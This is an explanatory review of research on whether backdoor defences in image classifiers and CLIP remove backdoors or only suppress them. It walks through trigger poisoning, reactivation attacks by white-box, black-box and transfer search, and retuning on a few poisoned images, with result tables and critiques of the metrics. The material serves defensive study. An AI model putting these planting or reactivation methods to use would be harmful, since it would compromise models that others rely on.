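# Do backdoor defences remove backdoors or only suppress them? Reactivation attacks as a test

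## Backdoors, defences and the attack success rate

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger can be a few coloured pixels in the corner of a photograph, a faint pattern laid over the whole image or, in a language model, a phrase. Researchers published the first of these attacks in 2017 and the first countermeasures a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys 183 papers on defences, nearly 60% of them about repairing a model after training.

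Researchers who propose such repairs usually declare success when the attacker's trigger stops working. Since 2024 several research groups have revived the backdoor in models that had passed this test, some by adjusting the trigger and some by briefly retraining the model. These results leave open whether the defences remove backdoors or only suppress them, and the answer depends heavily on what the usual test measures.

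### Planting a backdoor

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, dogs, ships and so on), with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. Suppose an attacker can tamper with 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, or 5%. She picks them from the nine classes other than "aeroplane", pastes a small white square into the bottom right corner of each, and changes its label to "aeroplane".

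Someone else then trains a model on the full set in the normal way. For the 47,500 unaltered images, the model has to recognise the subject to predict the label. In the 2,500 altered images, dogs, ships and trucks all carry the label "aeroplane", and only the white square predicts it. Training therefore strengthens the weights that connect the square to "aeroplane" and leaves the model's ability to classify other images intact. The trained model classifies a photograph of a dog as "dog", but classifies the same photograph as "aeroplane" when the square is added.

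Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the attacker's goal as one minimisation over the model's weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ measures the error, x is an image with its correct label y, δ is the trigger and t the target class. The left-hand term rewards normal behaviour on normal images, the right-hand term rewards the target label whenever the trigger is present. (The formula is an idealisation: it pairs every image with a triggered copy, whereas a real attacker gets by with a small fraction.)

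### Two percentages

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the usual definition, for a trigger function T and a set D of test images from outside the target class:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{|\{x\in D: f(T(x))=t\}|}{|D|}$$

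For the example above, the test set holds 10,000 images, of which 9,000 show something other than an aeroplane. With made-up but typical counts:

| Model | Correct on 10,000 clean images | Clean accuracy | "Aeroplane" on 9,000 triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 9,350 | 93.5% | 90 | 1% |
| Backdoored | 9,300 | 93.0% | 8,640 | 96% |
| Backdoored, then defended | 9,150 | 91.5% | 180 | 2% |

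The ASR excludes the 1,000 images of real aeroplanes because a model unaffected by the trigger would still classify them as aeroplanes, and including them would raise its score to about 10%.

Even with that correction, a never-poisoned model does not score zero, because it still misclassifies some dogs and ships as aeroplanes. The baseline therefore has to be measured, so *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports both percentages for the backdoored model and a matching clean one on the same triggered images. A few poisoned images can also raise the baseline. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained some of their near-clean control models with only ten poisoned images. For one common attack, this raised the ASR to between 11 and 16%, compared with 2 to 3% in a model that had never been trained on the trigger.

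ASR also doesn't measure whether the triggered images that are no longer classified as aeroplanes are classified correctly. The defended model in the table classifies 180 triggered images as aeroplanes, and its labels for the other 8,820 could be right or wrong. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) measures this with the recovery difference ratio, which is 1 − (accuracy on triggered images after the defence / clean accuracy before it). Zero means full recovery. If the defended model labelled 85% of its triggered images correctly, the ratio would be 1 − 0.85/0.93, or about 0.09.

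### The attacks

BadNets, the attack in the worked example, adds a fixed patch to the poisoned images and changes their labels. Blended faintly mixes one whole picture into each poisoned image, so the trigger covers every pixel instead of a corner. SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) computes a different, barely visible pattern for each image. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, and the warp is the trigger. Input-Aware trains a second network that generates a new trigger for every input.

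*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) classifies these attacks by what the attacker must be able to do. BadNets, Blended and SSBA require only that the attacker add images to a dataset, while WaNet and Input-Aware require control over the training run.

The label-consistent attack is more constrained because every label must stay correct. The attacker poisons only images of aeroplanes, first degrading them so that the aeroplane is hard to recognise and then adding the trigger. This leads the model to rely on the trigger instead. A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. However, the attacker can poison at most a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which has only 5,000 aeroplanes.

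### The defences

The defender in these experiments receives a finished model and suspects it has a backdoor, but does not know the trigger. The defender also has a small set of clean images, typically 5% of the training set. The obvious defence is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the clean images in the hope of removing the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean images often fails to remove a backdoor, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes over the clean images, and the ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The backdoored model already classified the clean images well, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The gradients were therefore tiny, and the weights hardly moved. Neurons involved in the backdoor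 changed no more than the others.

More elaborate defences add a way to target the backdoor. They differ in where they look for it and which part of the model they alter.

| Family | How it aims at the backdoor | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning: Fine-Pruning, ANP | Fine-Pruning picks neurons that stay inactive on clean images. ANP (Adversarial Neuron Pruning) picks neurons where a small disturbance causes large errors. | Switches off the selected neurons; Fine-Pruning then fine-tunes the remainder |
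| Trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF | Reconstructs a plausible trigger by optimisation. BTI-DBF first separates out the features that clean classification needs. | The weights throughout the network, by training on images that carry the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels |
| Distillation: NAD | Fine-tunes one copy of the model as a teacher | The weights of a second copy, which learns to match the teacher's intermediate layers |
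| Adversarial unlearning: i-BAU, SAU | Searches for small changes to clean images that cause errors. SAU concentrates on changes that fool both the backdoored model and the one under repair. | The weights throughout the network, by training on the altered images with correct labels |
| Modified fine-tuning: FT-SAM, FST | Changes the rule for updating the weights | FT-SAM: all weights, the largest ones most. FST: all weights, with a penalty that drives the final classification layer away from its backdoored values |

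FT-SAM was the remedy that Zhu and colleagues proposed for the failure they had diagnosed. They had noticed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have unusually large weights. At each step FT-SAM first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the error most, with a bigger allowance for bigger weights, and then computes the update from that worse position:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon)$$

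Here T holds the sizes of the current weights and ρ limits the shift. On the same attack, this lowered the ASR to 4.91%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR was 95.71% without a defence and fell to 2.47% with FT-SAM, 5.73% with i-BAU, 21.72% with Fine-Pruning, 23.69% with NAD, 30.12% with ANP and 63.38% with Neural Cleanse. This comparison was meant to promote FT-SAM, so the ranking deserves some caution.

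The ASR reported for the same attack and defence can differ widely between papers. Zhu and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0.84%, while Iwahana and colleagues found that it stayed at 100%. For FST, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) reports 1.66% and Iwahana and colleagues report 100%. All three teams poisoned 10% of the data and gave the defender 5% clean images, but they used slightly different versions of the same network and presumably trained them somewhat differently. So whether the original trigger still works after a defence can depend on details that few readers of a results table would check.

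### One score from two percentages

To rank defences, authors often fold the two percentages into a single score. BackdoorBench, the benchmark behind many of these comparisons, calls it the Defense Effectiveness Rating; Iwahana and colleagues call it the Defense Efficacy Rate. The abbreviation is DER either way. Xu and colleagues and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) give the same formula:

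$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

The two deltas are how much the defence lowers the ASR and clean accuracy. In the worked example, the ASR drops by 0.94 and clean accuracy by 0.015, so the DER is (0.94 − 0.015 + 1)/2, or about 0.96.

Iwahana and colleagues print the formula for this score with the two quantities swapped and a bracket misplaced. As printed, it returns negative numbers, although they state a range from 0 to 1, and anyone who implements it will get wrong values. Their own results are unaffected because they follow the correct formula. For one defence against BadNets, they report that accuracy fell from 93.81% to 91.30% and ASR from 100% to 33.10%. The correct formula gives 82.2 for these figures, and their table lists 82.19.

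A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 on this scale, as Neural Cleanse did against Blended in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, where it left accuracy and ASR unchanged. The maximum score depends on the attack's initial ASR. In the same paper, an attack that shifts every class to the next one, instead of sending everything to one class, has an initial ASR of only 74.42%, so even a perfect defence could score no more than 0.87. A defence can also score well while badly damaging the model. In the tables of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, a method called ABL scored 80.72 out of 100 because it reduced one attack's ASR to zero, even though clean accuracy fell from 84.49% to 48.06%.

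Xu and colleagues found a further problem in the accuracy term. BackdoorBench trains the victim models for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-Aware, with a learning rate that never decreases, which leaves them under-trained. Fine-tuning then improves their accuracy, but the max(0, ·) in the formula records the gain as zero. This happened in 13 of 15 leaderboard entries for such models and in none of 25 for properly trained ones. They also ran eight defences on near-identical models with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. Seven of the defences lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed most of the models. A drop in clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a defence affected the backdoor. Xu and colleagues state that their correction "says nothing about whether removal succeeded".

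Iwahana and colleagues nevertheless describe DER as a measure of how well a defence removes the backdoor. DER cannot measure removal, because it is calculated only from ASR for one trigger and clean accuracy. Many papers do not report even these two figures. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported ASR, while 48% and 39% respectively reported clean accuracy. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and plans around it.

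### What a low ASR is taken to show

A low ASR after a defence tends to stand in for three claims at once:

1. The original trigger no longer produces the target label.
2. No nearby trigger, and no small update to the weights, brings the behaviour back more easily than it could be created in a never-poisoned model.
3. The internal mechanism that connected the trigger to the target label is gone.

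ASR measures only how often the original trigger works, because it is computed by applying one fixed function T to the test images and counting the output labels. It does not measure how easily the backdoor can be revived, which depends on many possible triggers and weight changes and can only be judged by comparing models. It also does not measure the backdoor's mechanism, which involves the weights and internal activations.

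The 2% in the worked example doesn't show whether the defence removed the backdoor. A model with no trace of the backdoor would show the same 2%, but so could one that had learned to ignore a pure white square in one corner and still reacted to a grey one, or to a white one two pixels further in. The weights that linked the square to "aeroplane" might also be intact, with a few others now cancelling their effect. A small change to those few would then restore the link.

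A defence has suppressed a backdoor if the original trigger no longer works but the backdoor is easier to revive than it would be to create from scratch in a never-poisoned model. If reviving it is no easier than that, the defence has removed it. A removed backdoor may still leave traces in the model's activations. These could be inert, so finding one is a reason to suspect that the backdoor was only suppressed, but does not prove it.

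Zhu, Liang and Wu argue that a low ASR does not mean a backdoor has been eliminated. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. Both teams supported it by reactivating backdoors in defended models.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

Adversarial examples complicate any test for nearby triggers, because even image classifiers with no backdoor are vulnerable to them. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model misclassifies it. To build one, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some bound ρ, that makes f(x + δ) equal the class they want. Usually each image needs its own δ, but a universal perturbation is a single δ that works on most images. Although nobody planted it, it behaves much like a trigger.

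An attacker who modifies inputs until a defended model classifies them as "aeroplane" may have revived the backdoor, or may have found an adversarial example that would have worked on any model. The only way to distinguish these cases is to run the same search on a never-poisoned model. Min and colleagues found that an early form of their input-based attack also succeeded against a clean model, so they had to add a term to the optimisation to discourage this.

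Adversarial unlearning relies on this overlap. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* gives a theorem for its own defence. If the trigger changes an image by no more than ρ and works on every input to the backdoored model, then the defended model's error rate under that trigger cannot exceed its error rate under the worst change within ρ toward the label the backdoor produced. Lowering the worst-case rate therefore lowers the upper limit on the ASR. If the worst-case rate were zero, other triggers within the same bound would fail too. In practice, training covers only the changes the optimiser finds, and the theorem does not address later changes to the weights.

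How hard it is to revive a backdoor also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Zhu, Liang and Wu distinguish three situations. In a white-box attack, she can read the model's weights, compute how each pixel affects the output, and use that gradient to improve the trigger. In a black-box attack, she can only send inputs and see the output scores, so she has to search by trial and error. In a transfer attack, she may be able to make hardly any queries. She applies the defences the target is likely to have used to models of her own, finds a trigger that works on those models, and relies on it working on the target too. An attacker who trained the backdoored model is well placed to do this, because she already has the version from before the defence.

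Papers use the terms "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. Abad and colleagues also include the training data and procedure in white-box access, and call anything between full access and queries alone grey-box. Whether the attacker can change the weights or only read them matters more. Zhu, Liang and Wu's white-box attacker can only read them. Min and colleagues also retrain the defended model on a few poisoned examples, which requires changing the weights. They consider this unrealistic for an actual attacker and use it to find out how much of the backdoor is left.

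## Adjusting the original trigger until it works again

Zhu, Liang and Wu named the reactivation attack and presented it at NeurIPS in 2024. Earlier work on backdoor attacks had concentrated on planting the backdoor, and at test time the attacker reused the trigger from training. Zhu, Liang and Wu considered an attacker who continues after a defence has broken that trigger. In their scenario, a user has received a backdoored model, repaired it and put it into service. The attacker can no longer change the model's weights, but she still chooses the images she sends it, so she can change the trigger.

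### One small change for all images

Suppose the defended model from the worked example classifies a dog with the white square as "dog". The attacker keeps the square and looks for a faint pattern that, added to the image, brings back "aeroplane". She gets only one pattern, and it has to work on dogs, ships and trucks alike. Zhu, Liang and Wu pose this as a minimisation over the pattern Δ:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\rho}\ \sum_{(x_\xi,\,t)\in D_p}\Big[-\log p_t(x_{\xi+\Delta})-\lambda\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq t}\,p_k(x_{\xi+\Delta})\Big)\Big]$$

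Here ξ is the original trigger, t is the target class, and p with a subscript is the probability that the defended model assigns to that class. The attacker tunes the pattern on D_p, a set of triggered images that she can make herself. In the main experiments, this set has 1,000 images.

The first term is small when the model is confident in the target class, and the second, weighted by λ, is large when the model is confident in some other class. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and the model gives an image of a dog with the trigger 20% for "aeroplane" and 70% for "dog". With λ at 1, the two terms are 1.61 and 1.20. If the probabilities change to 60% and 30%, the terms drop to 0.51 and 0.36.

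The constraint under the "min" limits the change in any colour value to ρ. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a ρ of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. This is a fairly generous limit, since research on adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 more often allows 8.

The attacker adds the pattern, a universal perturbation, to images that already carry a trigger. The pattern can cover the whole image, even when the original trigger is a patch in one corner. For attacks such as SSBA and Input-Aware, where every image has its own trigger, the attacker adds the same pattern on top of each trigger.

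### With weights, with queries, with substitutes

An attacker who can read the weights solves the problem by projected gradient descent. She runs the defended model on a batch of triggered images and computes how the loss changes with each pixel of Δ. She then moves each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back any value above ρ, and repeats. Because all images share Δ, a change that lowers the loss on dogs but raises it on ships largely cancels out, so Δ becomes a pattern that pushes the model towards "aeroplane" whatever the image shows.

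An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute a gradient to follow, so for this case the authors adapted Square Attack, an existing random-search method that builds an adversarial example for one image at a time. It changes the colour values inside a randomly placed square, sends the altered image to the model, and keeps the change only if the returned scores improve. The adapted version, Universal Square Attack, tests each change on a set of triggered images. This takes many queries, since testing one change on 100 images requires 100.

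In the transfer attack, she looks for one pattern that works on all of her own defended models at once:

$$\Delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\rho}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}(\Delta;\,f_i)$$

Each f is one of her M substitutes, and 𝓛 is the same loss as before.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In their preprint of May 2024, Zhu, Liang and Wu planted seven kinds of backdoor in PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and repaired each model with six defences, giving 42 defended models. Five of the attacks were BadNets, Blended, SSBA, WaNet and Input-Aware. The other two were LF, which uses a smooth pattern without the sharp edges that make many triggers easy to detect, and Trojan, which uses a pattern designed to excite particular neurons. The average ASR over the seven attacks was 98.26% without any defence. With the defences it was as follows:

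| Defence | Original trigger | White-box reactivation | Black-box reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| All six | 16.98% | 93.92% | 59.93% |

In the bottom row, the defences cut the ASR to 17%, and the attacker gets it back to 94% if she can read the weights, or 60% if she can only send queries. These figures include some models with nothing to reactivate, because the defence had not suppressed the backdoor in the first place. Neural Cleanse left the ASR of Blended, LF, SSBA and WaNet between 97% and nearly 100%, identical to two decimals to the figures without a defence. Presumably its detection step found nothing suspicious and it returned the models unchanged.

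Without them, the average ASR after defence is 8.37%, and reactivation raises it to 93.29% white-box and 56.40% black-box. Four more models hardly passed the usual test of a low ASR after defence: NAD left 48% for Blended, 71% for SSBA and 75% for LF, and i-BAU left 27% for Blended. Only 34 of the 42 defended models had an ASR below 20%. On those 34, reactivation raises the average from 2.9% to 92.5% white-box and 57.0% black-box, so the white-box result hardly depends on the failed defences.

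On six models, the black-box search ended with a lower ASR than the original trigger gave, a flaw that the averages hide. For LF after NAD, the original trigger still worked on 75.47% of the images and the "reactivated" one on 17.01%. For Blended after NAD, the ASR fell from 47.64% to 14.14%. An attacker who compared the two triggers would have kept the original, so these entries understate what she can do.

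The paper also varies the size limit and the number of triggered images. The white-box attack had difficulty under tight limits but approached 100% success against every defence under loose ones. More images helped the white-box attack considerably but made little difference to the black-box one. The paper interprets this to mean that the hard part of the black-box attack is finding a single pattern that works on many images.

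### Transfer between defences

For the transfer attack, Zhu, Liang and Wu split the defences into a weak group (Neural Cleanse, NAD and i-BAU) and a strong group (FT-SAM, SAU and FST). They computed patterns on models from one group and tried them on models from the other. The average ASR reached 99.16% against Neural Cleanse, 99.51% against NAD, 85.18% against i-BAU, 80.55% against SAU and 70.33% against FST. The attack tended to work either very well or hardly at all, with ASR above 75% on 31 of these 35 models and below 25% on the other four.

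The preprint's transfer results for FT-SAM are unusable because somebody almost certainly copied the wrong column. All seven match the white-box results for i-BAU in the previous table to two decimal places, including an odd 21.78% for Input-Aware, even though both the attack and the defence are different.

The paper reports that transfer from strongly defended models works even better than the white-box attack, and calls this a serious threat. The comparison doesn't hold, because the two attacks had different limits. The white-box attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.05, while the transfer attacker had a limit of 1 on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 2.8, so the transfer attacker could not do that. But she could change four values by 0.5 each, which the white-box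 attacker could not. Under equal limits, a white-box attacker with a perfect search would do at least as well as the transfer attacker, because she could use the transferred pattern herself.

Even so, in the most realistic of the three scenarios, the attacker plants a backdoor, guesses roughly which defences the user might apply and prepares a new trigger in advance. This attacker would often have succeeded on the first attempt.

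### CLIP

Zhu, Liang and Wu repeated the white-box and transfer attacks on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. CLIP can classify a photograph into categories it was not specifically trained on by comparing it with a short description of each category and choosing the closest. The researchers planted backdoors in the published model by training it on poisoned pairs of images and captions, then tested it on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They tried two defences. The first was plain fine-tuning on clean pairs. The second, CleanCLIP, adds training on images alone and on text alone to weaken the association between the trigger and the attacker's caption.

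| Attack | After fine-tuning | White-box | Transfer | After CleanCLIP | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 64.60% | 82.05% | 82.73% | 17.29% | 57.76% | 47.30% |
| Blended | 49.77% | 96.57% | 98.64% | 18.57% | 89.61% | 72.65% |
| SIG | 30.91% | 92.56% | 87.99% | 21.68% | 87.04% | 82.55% |
| TrojanVQA | 82.07% | 97.14% | 97.46% | 49.82% | 87.43% | 78.25% |
| Average | 56.84% | 92.08% | 91.71% | 26.84% | 80.46% | 70.19% |

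The gains are large, and the transferred patterns do nearly as well as the white-box ones after fine-tuning. The authors suggest this is because the two defences are similar. An attacker whose substitutes differed more from the target might do worse.

None of the eight defended models had passed the usual test, though. The lowest ASR in the two "after" columns is 17.29%, and plain fine-tuning left the original trigger working more often than not. On CLIP, the attack strengthened triggers that a defence had weakened. That is useful to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence on whether a backdoor can survive after its trigger has stopped working. The table of control models also covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how CLIP without a backdoor would respond to the same search.

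### Adding noise to the queries

A black-box search works by comparing scores, and a defender can disturb the comparison by adding random noise to every incoming image. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this on models repaired with FST, FT-SAM, i-BAU and SAU. The figures without noise match the earlier black-box results for Blended. Averaged over the four defences:

| Size of noise | Clean accuracy | ASR of the reactivated trigger |
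|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 82.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 68.3% | 65.4% |

At the strongest noise setting, the model misclassifies almost a third of ordinary images, and the trigger still works on about two thirds of the images that contain it. Noise therefore looks like a poor defence, at least on its own, although the authors list it in their conclusion as a limitation of their attack.

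The detailed results also give reason to be careful with small differences. For SAU, the ASR rises from 71.99% to 84.11% as the noise increases from 0.01 to 0.02. Noise should not help the attacker, so chance alone can probably move a single entry by about ten points.

### Does the attack need a backdoor?

The main objection to all these results is that the search may only have found a universal perturbation, which would also fool a model that never had a backdoor. Triggers and universal perturbations can overlap closely. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) computed a universal perturbation on a benign, pre-trained model and then used it as the trigger for a BadNets-style attack. Such a trigger exploits a weakness that exists before anyone poisons the data and would remain even if a defence removed every effect of the poisoning. The paper also notes that Fine-Pruning may fail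 here, because the perturbation uses all neurons, not just those that stay inactive on clean images.

Zhu, Liang and Wu did run the necessary control, attacking never-poisoned models with the same bound of 0.05 and comparing the results with the averages for defended models. GTSRB, in the third row, is a dataset of German traffic signs, and VGG19-BN is a different network architecture.

| Network and dataset | Classes | White-box, never-poisoned | White-box, defended | Black-box, never-poisoned | Black-box, defended |
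|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 43 | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

In the first row, an attacker with the weights reaches 85% on a CIFAR-10 model that has no backdoor, so only the other nine points of the headline 94% can count as evidence of one. In the black-box test the difference is three points, and it disappears when the four models that Neural Cleanse failed to repair are excluded, because the rest average 56.40%.

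On the other datasets the gap is wider, and widest on Tiny ImageNet. This makes sense if the number of classes determines how hard it is to fool an ordinary model. With ten classes, a pattern that pushes images in roughly the right direction has a good chance of landing them in the target class. With 200 there are many more wrong classes for an image to end up in, so an attacker without a backdoor to build on has a much harder time. (GTSRB's high black-box control doesn't fit this neatly.)

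### Defence by defence

The paper concludes from the averages that defended models are more fragile than clean ones. This is true of most of the defences it tested on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for individual defences varies a lot.

In the white-box test, five of the six defences left models that were easier to attack than the control, by between 6 points (SAU) and 13 (Neural Cleanse). The exception was i-BAU, with an average attack success rate of 84.77%, compared with 85.00% for the control. i-BAU's average was this low because of one model. The attack reached only 21.78% on the Input-Aware backdoor after i-BAU, but averaged 95.27% on the other six i-BAU models. The transfer attack, which had a different size limit, reached 99.77% on the Input-Aware backdoor after i-BAU. These results are therefore not good evidence that i-BAU removes backdoors.

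In the black-box test three defences fell below the control's 56.98%: SAU at 43.23%, NAD at 54.04% and FST at 55.27%. NAD's average is this low because of the two cases in which the search did worse than the original trigger. It would have been 67.18% if the attacker had used the better trigger each time. FST's average is pulled down by a single result of 1.16% for LF, and the other six average 64.29%. The authors suggest that FST does relatively well here because it reinitialises the final layer, which cuts the backdoor's connection to the output. Its white-box result of 96.49% suggests that much of the backdoor remains in the earlier layers, as does the authors' measure of internal similarity to the backdoored model.

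SAU is the only defence with consistently low black-box figures, with five of its seven models below the control. A likely reason is that SAU trains on adversarially altered images, which makes a model harder to fool in general. Removing the backdoor can't explain the result, since the control has no backdoor and was still easier to attack. FT-SAM is at the other end, with all seven of its models above the control in the white-box test and six in the black-box test.

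The same reasoning applies in reverse to defences that came out worse than the control. The control models had not gone through a defence, and fine-tuning a network on 5% of its training data might make it easier to fool for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. The extra vulnerability of a defended model could therefore come from the backdoor, the defence or both. A better control would put never-poisoned models through each defence and then attack them. Xu and colleagues did the first step, running eight defences on models with no working backdoor, but they were interested in clean accuracy.

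### What the original trigger contributes

Zhu, Liang and Wu returned to the objection at the conference. In their slides, Zhu, Liang and Wu compare the original trigger, the adjusted trigger and a general universal perturbation that doesn't start from a trigger. They give three reasons for thinking that the adjusted trigger revives the old backdoor:

1. The adjusted trigger activates the model in much the same way as the original one, and both differ clearly from the general perturbation.
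2. A search that starts from the original trigger finds a working pattern more quickly and easily.
3. The original and adjusted triggers withstand random noise better than the added pattern does on its own.

The second point comes closest to testing for suppression. If a defended model had no more connection to the old trigger than to any other pattern, starting the search from that trigger should give the attacker little advantage. It may still give her some, because a trigger such as Blended visibly alters the image and could make any classifier less certain of the correct label. Running the same search from the same trigger on a never-poisoned model would show how much of the advantage comes from this effect.

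The other two points are weaker. The adjusted trigger differs from the original by at most 0.05, so the two images are nearly the same and should produce similar responses inside the model whether or not it has a backdoor. The noise result has a similar problem. The original trigger plus a faint pattern alters the image more than a faint pattern alone, so noise of a given size should disturb the combination less.

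### What survives the objection

The white-box results on CIFAR-10 are still some evidence that backdoors remain, because the ASR was above the control's average of 85% in 41 of the 42 defended models. But the control's ASR was already so high that a backdoor could raise it only slightly.

Tiny ImageNet offers better evidence. The published average ASR there was 71.04% across all the defended models, against 39.76% for the control. That average may include models whose defences failed completely, as Neural Cleanse did on CIFAR-10, but such failures could hardly account for the whole gap. If each failure had an ASR of 100% and every other model matched the control, more than half of the models would have to be failures to produce that average. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's complete failures made up fewer than one in ten. So the defences probably only suppressed many of the backdoors on Tiny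 ImageNet, provided that they had not themselves made the models easier to fool.

The black-box results on CIFAR-10 give no such support, except perhaps for FT-SAM. A tighter size limit would have made them more informative, because an ordinary model would be harder to fool, while an attacker might still succeed against a model whose backdoor had survived. Zhu, Liang and Wu varied the limit from 0.01 to 0.09, but their plot shows only defended models.

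## Retraining the defended model on a few poisoned examples

A thorough search can find a new trigger that works on almost any CIFAR-10 classifier, so finding one is weak evidence that a backdoor has survived. Min and colleagues instead trained defended models a little further on a handful of poisoned images and measured how much of the backdoor came back. So little training has hardly any effect on a model that was never poisoned, which gives this test a much clearer baseline than a trigger search.

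### The retuning attack

If a defence has left most of the backdoor in the worked example intact, a small update to the weights can undo the repair. If it has taken the backdoor apart, the same update would have to build the link between the white square and "aeroplane" from nothing, and a few images should not be enough for that. On CIFAR-10, the test works as follows:

1. Take a defended model on which the original trigger no longer works.
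2. Assemble 1,000 training images. A few carry the original trigger and the target label. The rest are clean and correctly labelled, so that the model does not lose clean accuracy.
3. Train the model on this set for five epochs (five passes over the images).
4. Measure the ASR of the original trigger again.

Min and colleagues put the number of poisoned images at less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attacker planted it with 2,500 images, so the limit would be 24. Their appendix gives much smaller numbers:

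| Attack | Poisoned images, CIFAR-10 | Share of the original 2,500 | Poisoned images, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 0.2% | 25 |
| Blended | 1 | 0.04% | 10 |
| SSBA | 10 | 0.4% | 35 |
| Label-consistent | 2 | 0.08% | not tested |

For Blended, the retuning set contains one poisoned image and 999 clean ones, and the model trains on it five times. The counts for CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, don't quite stay within the stated limit, since 25 BadNets images are exactly 1% of the original 2,500 and 35 SSBA images are 1.4%. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images, so the same counts stay below 1%.

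### How much came back

Min and colleagues repaired their backdoored models with five defences: ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. They ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, and repeated them with two larger networks and with 1% and 10% of the data poisoned. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and their detailed tables for these datasets cover only FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. They left out the label-consistent attack on both datasets because it did not reliably produce a backdoor.

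For comparison, they also retuned a never-poisoned model and a backdoored model that had undergone exact purification. Exact purification is an idealised defence in which the defender knows the true trigger. She adds it to 10% of her clean images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the resulting data for 20 epochs. A real defender couldn't do this without the trigger, but it shows what a repair with perfect information achieves.

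For ResNet-18 with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR was as follows (in %, averaged over three runs):

| Model | Before retuning, average | BadNets, retuned | Blended, retuned | SSBA, retuned | Label-consistent, retuned | After retuning, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
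| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 | 92.1 |

All five defences had passed the usual test, with an average ASR of 3% or less. Retuning the defended models on five BadNets images then returned the ASR of each to 100%, while the same retuning left the never-poisoned model at 0.2%. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points, so someone checking only that figure would not have noticed the retuning.

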